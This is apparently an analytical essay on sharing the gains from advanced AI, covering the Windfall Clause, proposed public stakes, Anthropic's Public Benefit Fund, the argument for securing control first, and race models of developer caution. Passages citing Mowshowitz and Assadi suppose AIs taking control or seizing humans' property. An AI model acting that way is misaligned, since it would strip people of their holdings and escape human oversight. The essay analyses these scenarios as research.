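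Spreading copies of a model around the world protects shareholders but makes the model easier to steal, because a thief has more places to take it from. The scheme with keys doesn't require extra copies. It might even improve safety if foreign states used it to enforce a pause, but they could also use it for blackmail.

### A promise made before the fortune exists

People without savings can get a stake only if someone gives it to them, and a gift is easiest to make before anyone knows what it is worth. A 5% stake in Anthropic was worth $50 million at the $1 billion valuation the forum commenter mentioned, and $75 billion at the listing price. Founders who would have given away $50 million without much thought might fight hard to keep $75 billion.

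*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes a contract that uses this difference. A company would bind itself to donate part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The amount would depend on the company's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profit within its bracket.

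| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates as an illustration and expect a final version to differ. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, so it would have owed nothing. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was the only firm they knew of in the second bracket, and they found no company in history that had reached the third.

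As an example, they imagine a company with a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is expected to produce $268 trillion. The company pays nothing on its first $268 billion of profit. It pays $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion, at a rate of 1%, and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, at 20%. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of its profit.

In 2020 that promise would have cost very little. Suppose a laboratory's directors had put the chance of ever owing this sum at one in a thousand. The expected cost in 2060 would be $488 million, which a company could cover by setting aside about $69 million in 2020 at 5% interest. The probability is invented, but O'Keefe and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that American company law allows the clause. Directors have to act in the company's interest, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect courts to judge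 the promise by its likely cost on the day of signing. Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stock options in 2005, when the company was valued at $100 million. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that did not make the original grant unreasonable.

In return, the company would gain benefits such as a better reputation and an easier time hiring researchers who care about the effects of their work. Governments might also be less inclined to seize a company that has promised to share its profits with the public. Bostrom similarly hopes that well-connected shareholders will protect AGI Corp, but here the protection would come from the people who expect a payment.

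### When the clause would pay

The high thresholds make the clause easy to sign, but they also let a company become extraordinarily rich and owe hardly anything. The table below compares the donation with 5% of the same profit, assuming a world economy of $120 trillion, roughly its present size.

| Annual profit | Donation under the Windfall Clause | 5% of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing | $5 billion |
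| $1 trillion | $8.8 billion | $50 billion |
| $3 trillion | $371 billion | $150 billion |
| $15 trillion | $3.7 trillion | $750 billion |

Under the clause, a company pays more than a flat 5% only when its profit exceeds about $1.5 trillion. The clause is insurance against one company earning a noticeable part of the world's income. It would do little for people who lost their jobs to several very large companies that each earned less than that.

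A company can also avoid reporting a profit by spending everything it earns on data centres, perhaps for many years. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider basing the donation on the company's market value, which managers can't easily hold down without annoying their shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit, but it could pay in shares. In one variant, a charity receives bonds that it can convert into shares only after the windfall has arrived. OpenAI had tried a related idea by capping its investors' profits.

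O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who should benefit. The money might go to every country equally, to every person equally, or to poor countries first. They do specify that the organisation distributing the money is a party to the contract, which matters for enforcement because it gives an outsider standing to demand payment.

### The public stakes proposed in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were worth so much that even a small promised share was expensive. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, which would own investments for the public. In July it suggested that each leading American developer give 5%. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a public stake of about half.

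At the November valuations, 5% of Anthropic and 5% of OpenAI would together be worth about $137 billion, or about $400 for each American. Half of both companies would be worth about $4,000 per American. If a fund paid out 4% of its value every year, the smaller stake would bring each person $16 a year and the larger one $160. Even if both companies became ten times as valuable, a 5% stake would pay only $160 a year, so it could not replace a lost salary at anything near present values. Like the Windfall Clause, it matters mainly if these companies come to earn a large share of all income. A fund for Americans alone would exclude the same 95.8% of humanity as the nationalised project that Bostrom criticises.

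The two stakes could also bring different amounts of power. A holder of 5% can object at shareholder meetings but rarely decides anything. In a company with one vote per share, a government with half the shares could block most decisions and would need few votes from other shareholders to pass them. It would have much less power at Anthropic, where half of the ordinary voting shares would carry only about 25% of the votes on general matters. A law that gave the public half the shares would therefore need a separate provision on whether the public also got half the control.

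The government might also have to pay for the shares, because courts could regard a compulsory transfer as a taking of property that requires compensation. In that case, half of Anthropic would cost about $750 billion at the listing price, and taxpayers would be paying full price for the public's shares. Congress could try a tax that companies pay in stock, but the companies would presumably challenge it. A voluntary gift of 5% avoids this dispute but lets the givers set the terms.

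### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October, shortly before its listing, Anthropic announced a gift of its own, a commitment of 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The first 5% needs stockholder approval and the later additions are not automatic, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. If the approval is an ordinary shareholder matter, the founders' special share is enough to carry the vote.

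The fund could donate to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as people whose jobs AI has affected. Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political donations. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock to a new 'public benefit'*. Anthropic says these commitments total roughly 20% of its shares. The fund's 5% is about a quarter of that, and the rest comes from individuals' pledges and the matching scheme.

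The fund combines two of the variants that O'Keefe and colleagues considered, since the contribution depends on market value and the company pays it in shares. Anthropic now trades publicly, so its market value is easy to observe. But when the company announced the fund, it had not disclosed the baseline, how it would count the steps, or whether there was a ceiling.

The method of counting steps could matter more than the initial 5%. Suppose Anthropic's value rises to ten times the baseline. If each step is a rise of half the baseline, there are 18 steps and the fund could reach 41% of the company. If each step is a rise of 50% over the previous step, there are only 5 and the fund could reach 15%. The announcement is therefore compatible with a stake close to what Sanders wants or one about a third of that size. Because the additions are discretionary, the board could also leave the fund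 at 5%.

Anthropic's board can wait until it knows how much the next 2% is worth before deciding whether it still wants to give it, which gives up much of the advantage of promising early. Under the Windfall Clause, directors sign while the cost seems remote, and the company has to pay when it becomes large. By the time Anthropic's board decides, it would answer to public shareholders, whose stakes would shrink with each addition.

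### Votes, income and the power to revoke

| Arrangement | Who would hold the votes | Who would receive the income | Who could revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, in proportion to the votes their shares carry | People, funds and states that can afford shares | The host government, by seizure or heavy taxes |
| Windfall Clause | The company's existing owners | Whoever the contract names | The company and the distributor together, or a court that refuses to enforce it |
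| National fund, with 5% or half of the shares | The fund's managers or the government, if the shares carry votes | The public, through the fund | The legislature, if a statute creates the fund |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Not disclosed in October; Anthropic owns the company that holds the shares | Charities and groups that the fund chooses | Probably Anthropic, unless the governance terms prevent it |

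Anthropic planned to set up the fund as a limited liability company that it owns entirely. It says this gives it more flexibility than an ordinary charity, for instance to pay people directly. But it also means that Anthropic both makes the promise and owns the fund that receives the money. If a later board wanted to reduce the gifts, nobody outside would have an obvious right to sue, whereas the distributor under a Windfall Clause could. Anthropic said it would publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, and those terms could fix this, perhaps by giving independent trustees the right to enforce the gift.

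Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, recommended on X that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public. A company cannot easily take back shares that millions of people own, so this promise would be the hardest to break. But poor owners could sell early and at low prices, as Russians did with their vouchers. An independent fund that could not sell for a fixed number of years would prevent this, although somebody would still have to choose its managers and decide how they should vote if the company's safety staff asked for a pause.

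## The case for securing control before dividing anything

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who imagine how easy life would be if an owl helped them build nests, looked after their old and young, and watched for the neighbourhood cat. They decide to search for an owl's egg or an abandoned owlet. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should learn to tame owls first. The others reply that taming an owl sounds very difficult and that finding an egg will be hard enough, so they will start with the egg. Most of the flock flies off. The two or three who stay behind find it hard to work out how to tame an owl without one to practise on, and they worry that the others will return with an egg before they have learned how. Bostrom doesn't say how the story ends.

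The sparrows in the fable never discuss who will get the owl's help first. Suppose the birds who stayed behind had spent the afternoon drawing up a schedule of the owl's working hours. Even a fair schedule would be useless if the owl ate them. People who want to secure control first think that companies and governments are now drawing up a similar schedule for AI.

The fable also raises a problem for this view. If researchers need real systems to practise on, somebody has to pay for those systems and own them. Some division then has to come first, and the practical dispute is over how much more to divide before control is secured.

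Four arguments support waiting to divide ownership and gains until AI is under control. A share of an uncontrolled system may be worth nothing. Bargaining uses up time and trust needed for safety work. Visible gains attract rivals and encourage secrecy. Finally, people who decide now may permanently commit to terms they chose with too little knowledge.

### What a share is worth without control

Suppose that shares in an AI project pay out only if its operators keep control of the AI. With invented numbers, a party that holds 50% of a project with a 0.4 chance of staying under control can expect 20% of the total gains. If giving up a fifth of its stake, which would leave it with 40%, raised that chance to 0.6, it could expect 24%. The party should therefore accept the smaller stake, and it would break even if its stake fell to a third of the project.

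The safer project looks even better to a party that dislikes risk. Forethought's example uses logarithmic utility. With that utility, 10,000 units to divide, and 1 unit left for the party if the operators lose control, the party would value the 50% share at about 30 guaranteed units and the safer project's 40% share at about 145.

Both sums count a loss of control as earning nothing, though in a severe case people would die. If the party thinks a loss of control would be as bad as owning the whole would be good, the riskier project is worth −0.40 to it and the safer one −0.16, so it should build neither. Even full ownership wouldn't make the riskier project worthwhile, and the safer one would be worthwhile only if the party held more than two-thirds of it.

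When one party wins a larger share, it alone benefits, but everyone suffers if the project becomes more dangerous. Suppose a party holds 40% and the chance of securing control of the AI is 0.6. The party could demand another ten percentage points, but the quarrel would distract the project from safety work.

| What the party does | Its expected part | Everyone else's expected part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
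| Keeps 40%; the chance of control stays at 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Takes 50%; the chance falls to 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Takes 50%; the chance falls to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the party gains 0.01 and the others lose 0.11, so a party that looks only at its own expected income would make the demand. People who own no part of the project would also face the extra danger, but the table does not include them.

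The same multiplication can favour settling early. Suppose a laboratory with a 50% stake gives a fifth of it to a rival, which agrees in return to stop racing and let inspectors into its data centres. If the deal raises the chance of control from 0.4 to 0.6, the laboratory's expected share rises from 0.20 to 0.24. Anyone who uses this calculation to argue for waiting therefore has to show that settling early makes control less likely.

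### Whether present claims would survive

Even if an AI system is well controlled, whoever controls it might decide to ignore its shareholders and not pay them. Debate over this grew after the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel published the essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The essay considers a future in which machines do all the work, nearly all income goes to the machines' owners, and the most successful investors eventually own galaxies.

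Mowshowitz, in *dos capital*, grants that this conclusion follows from its premises, but he objects to those premises, such as that people survive, that they rather than the AIs hold most of the capital, and that somebody keeps respecting property claims of any size. He quotes Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about uncontrolled AI, who compared such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Mowshowitz also quotes Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, who found it odd that AI could become so capable yet still obey humans and 2025 property law.

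Mowshowitz argues that in such a world, it would be bad either to let AIs own property or to forbid it. If they are allowed to own it, they will invest better than people do and end up with almost everything. If they aren't, it will be hard for them to trade or for the economy to use them. He also expects that AIs would eventually agree to take what humans still owned while respecting one another's property, because wealthy groups without power have often lost their wealth that way.

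A share might not be honored even in good outcomes. An AI that cared about everyone would have no obvious reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived. And a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him might stay even if the board had a legal right to dismiss him.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi defends the opposite view. He proposes letting AIs own property so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. He would limit this to AIs with lasting goals, which he thinks current models lack. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, so he has a professional interest in the industry's growth, though this doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

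His main example is Alaska. In *48*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, he told Daniel Filan (2026) that all property in the state is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He argues that they don't mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and people who expect to lose their property have little reason to work or invest. He also cites the Bolsheviks' confiscation of land and factories after 1917. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse.

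Filan was not convinced that this would protect people who produce nothing. Alaskans do useful work, and a person in another state can easily imagine being in their position. AIs could distinguish those who still contribute from those who don't, and feel safe because they still contribute. Assadi replied that if better AIs keep arriving, each kind can expect to become obsolete one day while still owning what it has saved, just like the humans. So even the weakest AIs still at work would have a reason to object when others proposed to rob the humans.

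That reply works only if AI progress continues and older AIs cannot keep up. Assadi said that if AIs could upgrade themselves indefinitely, perhaps people could too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade, since engineers can record how they trained a model and inspect its workings far more closely than a brain's. Neither side has evidence about how such AIs would behave, so Assadi has given a reason why they might respect property, but little ground for relying on them to do so.

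Under Assadi's scheme, people could keep land, data centres and companies, but nobody would own the AIs. To recover the cost of training one, a company would have to persuade it to hand over part of its wages. Someone who bought Anthropic shares for the income from its models would have a much less certain claim to that income, even in the future that Assadi thinks is safest for property.

Another defence assumes that developers can get AI to follow published rules, including rules to obey the law and defer to a company board. An executive who wanted to become a dictator would have to change those rules publicly, or secretly with the help of many colleagues. Existing property might then survive, partly because its owners would have influence and partly because nobody would have time to design a replacement. A share register would also be a convenient basis for dividing the gains, since it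 already lists names and amounts. But if a handful of people controlled the system, they might find it even easier to split the gains equally among themselves.

Present claims on a powerful AI system or its gains seem most likely to survive if the operators control the system and answer to courts and governments. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) similarly argues that property and contracts in space settlements would still need someone to enforce them. The need for enforcement supports putting control first, but it doesn't show that issuing shares early is a mistake, because if control succeeds, the courts can honour shares issued in 2026 as easily as shares issued in 2036.

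### The victory party before the battle

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky divided building a safe superintelligence into three tasks. Designers must keep the system's goal stable while it rewrites itself, choose something good for it to do, and specify that goal in a way that doesn't wipe out humanity. He thought the last task was the hardest. An AI trained to make people smile, for example, might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He argued that the designers' intentions won't affect the outcome until someone solves this problem.

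He worried that people would argue about what a superintelligence should do instead of working out how to build one safely, because arguing is easier and more fun. He compared this to planning a victory party before winning the battle. To discourage it on a mailing list where people discussed his work, he required anyone who wanted to speculate about what his proposed system would decide to donate to his institute, though people could still point out problems with the design for free. The donation was $10 for 48 hours, $50 for a month or $200 for a year.

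Yudkowsky thought the choice of goal mattered. He wrote that a project can fail as easily at the last step as at the first, and that most successful revolutions went wrong when the new rulers had to treat people well. But he objected to giving the choice so much attention so early.

The argument works well for the mailing list because the same few volunteers would have had to do both kinds of thinking. It applies less well to a large company, where lawyers negotiate the share terms while researchers test the models, so stopping the negotiations wouldn't improve the tests. Heads of government are more like the volunteers because they have little time for AI. If two of them spend a summit arguing about revenue, they may never discuss inspecting data centres.

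A bargain over shares might also damage the trust governments need for inspections. Each government will suspect the other of misrepresenting its progress to get better terms, and may then doubt what it hears about accidents. But negotiators sometimes build trust by keeping small promises about money before making larger ones about security. Yudkowsky's essay gives no evidence on whether bargaining would damage trust or build it, so the claim about trust is less well supported than the one about time.

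### Prizes that people can see

Yudkowsky also told designers to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the first system. If the programmers' values will shape the future, everyone with different values has a reason to stop them or get there first. He proposed that the system try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further together, rather than follow values the programmers chose. It would act only where those wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

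He tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers competent enough to build a safe superintelligence, and asking what advice he would give them. They would ignore advice to adopt his values, as he would ignore advice to adopt theirs. But each side might accept a rule requiring both to consult all of humanity. Anyone who thinks he should own the world can't complain that he fares worse under the rule than anyone else.

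Yudkowsky admitted he didn't know whether two careful projects following this rule would still have something to fight over. He knew of only one project that was careful enough, so he had no real case to examine. A later article on the reference site Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, says the idea is meant for designers who are extremely confident they can make an AI pursue complicated goals, so developers who lack that confidence can't use it to decide what to build now.

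The idea is also much closer to an early settlement than it may seem. A developer that credibly promised to use its system for what all of humanity wants would have settled that everyone benefits, while leaving open what each person gets. Such a promise would calm rivals only if they heard it before the race was over. Taken this far, Yudkowsky's advice supports an early public pledge that the winner will get no special reward.

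Ordinary bargaining over shares can have the opposite effect. In the deal between two great powers described earlier, a side can demand more if it is more likely to win. If both know that talks will start in two years, each can improve its terms by building faster until then. A side that is behind has a reason to exaggerate its progress or hide its failures, including accidents that researchers elsewhere could learn from. And if the agreement promises a share to every leading developer, companies that might have stayed out have a reason to become one.

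Avoiding discussion of how to divide the gains would not remove the prize for coming first, however, since anyone can look up what Anthropic's shares cost. The danger comes mainly from settlements that give more to whoever is ahead when they take effect. A settlement that divided the gains equally, or took part of them from the winner, would make coming first less valuable.

### Deciding before people know enough

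The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill argue for postponing the largest decisions for much longer. They call this delay the long reflection, a period in which humanity is safe from destroying itself and takes its time to work out what kind of future would be best. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from Ord's *The Precipice* that describes it as having room to breathe. People would achieve safety first, then reflect, and only then commit to something like settling the galaxy.

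In 2018 interviews collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating the question for 10,000 years, or, in another interview, a million years. Either period would be short compared with the billions of years humanity might have ahead. His reason is that intelligent and well-meaning people have been badly wrong about morality before. Aristotle, for example, thought slavery was justified because it let other people live well. If people today are making comparable mistakes, a permanent division of the universe could spread them very widely.

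MacAskill would lock in as little as possible at the start. He would work on things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as improving people's knowledge and ability to cooperate. He called it reckless to let even a well-controlled AI work out what is right and then do it. The AI could offer arguments, but people would decide.

Yudkowsky also worried about irreversible steps. He rejected giving each person a separate AI-granted wish because the programmers would have to get the rules between individuals exactly right on their first try. He argued that people who start with a joint decision can later choose to divide things up, but people who start by dividing can't go back to a joint decision. He also refused to write a bill of rights into the system, guessing that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

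MacAskill is less hostile to division. In one of the 2018 interviews he suggested that the ten billion people then alive could each receive an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and then trade. He thought this would probably turn out fairly well, but he wasn't sure anyone could enforce it, and if there is a correct answer about what matters, many of the owners might not find it. In February 2026 he told Robert Wiblin that trying to lock in today's best guesses forever risks building in errors that nobody can see yet. In the same interview he said it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. The members of such a coalition would have to agree on at least some terms before it started.

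This counts more heavily against a settlement the longer it lasts and the more it covers. A permanent treaty dividing space between two powers would be the kind of mistake that Ord and MacAskill fear. A 5% public stake in Anthropic matters much less, because a later government can tax it, add to it or buy it back. The argument therefore gives little reason to postpone divisions of that kind.

The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, doubts how much people gain by leaving moral questions to their descendants. If careful and open-minded people end up in charge, he argues, humanity will already have avoided most of the bad futures. The worst outcomes are more likely to come from irreversible events that happen before anyone has reflected at all. Reaching safety might require decisions that are hard to undo, such as giving a world authority the power to inspect every data centre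 and shut down dangerous projects. Whoever ran that authority might later prefer not to let anyone reflect.

### When nobody has agreed, possession decides

Gloor's doubt points to a problem for all four arguments. Suppose a laboratory and two governments agree to leave the shares open until control is established, and the laboratory succeeds. It now has a system that follows instructions, that nobody can steal, and that earns all the income. The governments can ask for a share, but they no longer have much to offer in return, and it is too late for the bargains that depended on nobody knowing who would win. By postponing the division, the three parties have in effect given everything to the laboratory without deciding to.

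If democratic control fails, Mowshowitz expects the future to depend on whoever has taken control in practice, which he thinks would most likely be the AIs themselves. If a small group of people kept control, he expects that most such groups would share some of the wealth but keep the power. People who had no capital and whose work had no market value would depend on charity that they had no way to demand.

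It is better to rely on charity from a safe system than to have a contractual share in one that causes a disaster. But this is a reason to put control first only if securing control competes with dividing the gains, and it may not. A developer that expects to keep all the gains has more reason to hurry than one that has promised most of them to others. Governments that expect to be left out may try to seize the project before it succeeds, when its controls are weakest.

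A rule against dividing anything until AI is under control would make control impossible, because the parties have to divide decision rights first. A system is under control only if it is subject to an authority that everyone concerned accepts, so they must already have settled who may give it orders, pause it and shut it down.

The view is more plausible as a rule about income. The parties could agree early on who may stop the system, promise that nobody will be left with nothing, and postpone the exact percentages. Yudkowsky proposed roughly this, with everyone included from the beginning and the details left for later. States have sometimes frozen rival claims in a similar way, as they did in Antarctica. A freeze on income from AI would also have to stop the leading developer from using its lead to take possession while the others waited, which would require inspectors and penalties much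 like those of a safety agreement.

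## Does a promised share of the prize make developers more careful?

The case for settling early depends partly on the claim that a developer will take fewer risks to win if it knows it will get something when a rival wins. The leading AI developers have no such agreement, so nobody can check this by watching them. Economists and philosophers have instead used formal models, which can show what has to be true for the claim to hold and how large the share has to be, but not what real companies will do.

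### A race in which caution costs speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety level affects the outcome. If it is 0.7, there is a 70% chance that the winner's AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster.

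Every team values a disaster at 0 and winning with a safe AI at 1. If a rival wins with a safe AI, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 0 is as happy with a rival's safe win as with its own, while a team with enmity 1 thinks it is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The follower can still win if it sets its safety more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety of *s*, the follower can get almost *s* − 0.2 by overtaking, or (1 − *e*)*s* by letting the leader win, where *e* is the follower's enmity. The follower does better by overtaking when *s* is above 0.2/*e*. The leader chooses 0.2/*e*, or 1 if that is lower, because this is the highest safety level at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

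At enmity 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The chance falls to 60% at enmity 0.5 and 20% at 0.25. Once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution. The follower never overtakes in these cases, and the danger comes from the precautions the leader skips to stay ahead. The size of the lead matters as much as enmity does. With a lead of only 0.05, even teams with an enmity of 0.25 face an 80% chance of disaster.

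The table gives the average chance of disaster, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues. The maximum capability is set to 1, so a team gains as much speed by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
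| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and extra teams usually raise it. Extra teams can lower it when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With a maximum capability of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams cut their precautions in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to come first out of five than out of two.

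The teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to cut corners. Knowing every team's capability can be safer or more dangerous than knowing only one's own, depending on the other numbers. In the table, the risk is never higher when teams know everyone's capability than when each knows only its own. But with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 19% if they know both capabilities and 5% if each knows only its own.

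Agreements that need inspectors could still help despite this, because knowing whether a rival has stopped differs from knowing how strong it is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can each keep advancing a technology at the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' income. The risk comes from developing the technology, not using it, so a firm that stops can keep earning from what it has. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the leading firm will advance only up to a limit. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty. Inspectors might therefore do more good by reporting whether a rival is still training than how good its newest model is.

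### How large the share has to be

Enmity can stand for many things, including lost income. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the Windfall Clause to the same race, with every firm pledging the same share of the prize. If the firms value the donations as highly as their own income, pledging half the prize halves their enmity. For the two teams with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, this would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. If they value donated money at only 60% of their own, the chance falls only to 36%. If they place no value on donated money, the pledge has no effect on safety.

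In Bova and colleagues' main example, two firms with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2 have about a 23% chance of disaster without a pledge. If they value donated money at least about 60% as much as their own income, both would be better off pledging the entire prize, which removes the danger completely. Each firm gives up everything it might have won but escapes the risk of disaster. The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm has to commit first.

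Firms seldom want to abandon the pledge even after they learn who is ahead. One exception is a leader so far ahead that it would have been completely safe anyway, since it gives up part of the prize and gains no extra safety. All of this assumes that the winner keeps its word and that the prize can be divided like money.

Tan (2025) reaches a much less encouraging conclusion about small shares in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two players are deciding when to deploy a powerful AI. Whoever deploys first pays for the investment and, if the system works, gets most of the prize. If it fails, both suffer equally, whoever deployed it. Each player assumes the other will deploy if it doesn't, so it expects to face the risk of disaster either way. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect a player's choice between going first and going second.

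Suppose the investment costs 1, a disaster would cost each player 10, and the system has a 50% chance of working. If the winner takes everything, each player wants to go first if the prize is worth more than 2. But a player expects to profit from deploying only if the prize is worth more than 12, and the two players together expect to profit only if it is worth more than 22. When the prize is between 2 and 12, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", both players rush to deploy a system on which they expect to lose.

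Giving the second player a share raises the point at which going first becomes attractive.

| Second player's share of the prize | Prize above which each player wants to go first |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| 5% | 2.2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 45.5% | 22 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

Promising a 5% share of the prize changes almost nothing. The share has to reach about 45% for the players to wait as long as would be best for both. The more dangerous the technology, the closer the split has to be to equal. If each player would lose 100 in a disaster, the required share is 49.5%.

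Tan's result differs from that of Bova and colleagues mostly because the players assume different things about each other. In Tan's model the race is already under way, and nobody can persuade a rival to stop. Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) on the period before a race begins, when mutual restraint can be stable if the players fear the disaster more than they value the advantage of going first. This gives some support to settling shares early, since a share far too small to stop a race might still be enough to prevent one.

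### Three laboratories and one prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, November 2026) estimates how much of the danger comes from the contest for the prize. It covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers. A laboratory that goes more slowly learns more about safety before it reaches each new level of capability.

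A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys the value of all three. If they avoid one, each keeps its own business, and one also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as a single business. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee the prize.

The racing laboratories spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they spend only 0.06%. The period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 6%. If the rule can delay them by at most 12 months, the chance is still 47%.

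The difference comes from two forces, the contest for the prize and the fact that each laboratory counts only its own third of the damage its speed might do to the industry. Gan measures the strength of each force by how much another month of delay must reduce total hazard before a laboratory will accept it. Total hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period, and a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a total of about 139 points.

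| Forces at work | Cut in total hazard a laboratory requires for a month's delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 points | 6% |
| Laboratories ignore the others' losses | 0.75 points | 12% |
| Contest for the prize | 2.75 points | 33% |
| Both | 8.25 points | 75% |

The last row requires 8.25 points, whereas it would require 3.25 if the two forces added up. The requirement is higher because a laboratory that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a cut to offset any reason to hurry, and the contest gives it a strong reason.

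This is why the order of removal matters. If governments remove the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If they first make each laboratory count all the hazard its research adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. Averaged over the two orders, removing the contest closes 65% of the gap. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap if done first and 20% if done second, an average of 44%.

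The average is a reasonable estimate of how much the contest is to blame, but it is less useful for judging a policy. Under an agreement that only shares the prize, laboratories would still ignore one another's losses, so the larger figures apply. The smaller ones would apply if governments had already held developers accountable for the danger. Tan suggests one way to do this, a large deposit that a developer forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate.

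Splitting the whole prize equally, no matter who wins, has the same effect in this model as removing the contest. The same formulas give smaller effects for smaller pledges. The row on the public assumes that laboratories don't value money they give away.

| What happens to the prize | Cut in total hazard a laboratory requires for a month's delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The winner keeps everything | 8.25 points | 75% |
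| The laboratories split 5% of it equally | 7.9 points | Between 66% and 75% |
| The winner gives half to the public | 5.75 points | Between 53% and 66% |
| The laboratories split half of it equally | 4.5 points | 49% |
| The laboratories split all of it equally | 0.75 points | 12% |

Giving money to rivals slows the race more than giving the same amount to the public, because it also makes losing less painful. But an agreement among competitors to share most of their winnings would be much less popular than a public fund, and competition authorities might well forbid it. On these numbers, public stakes of the size OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026 would hardly slow anyone down, though they may be worth having for other reasons.

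### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions. Gan took both from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories in the model chose to spend that much. The contest is strong in the results partly because Gan made it strong enough to produce the assumed speed.

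No contest of any strength makes the laboratories settle on 50% if the dangerous period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%. In the second case, impatience and indifference to others' losses already push the laboratories beyond 50% without any contest. The exercise also assumes that each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, whereas real ones would react when a rival pulled ahead.

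Within these limits, the direction of the result holds up fairly well. When Gan varied the assumptions one at a time, removing the contest first closed 69% to 96% of the gap in the cases reported. The percentages matter much less than the finding that two fairly ordinary motives can multiply each other's effect.

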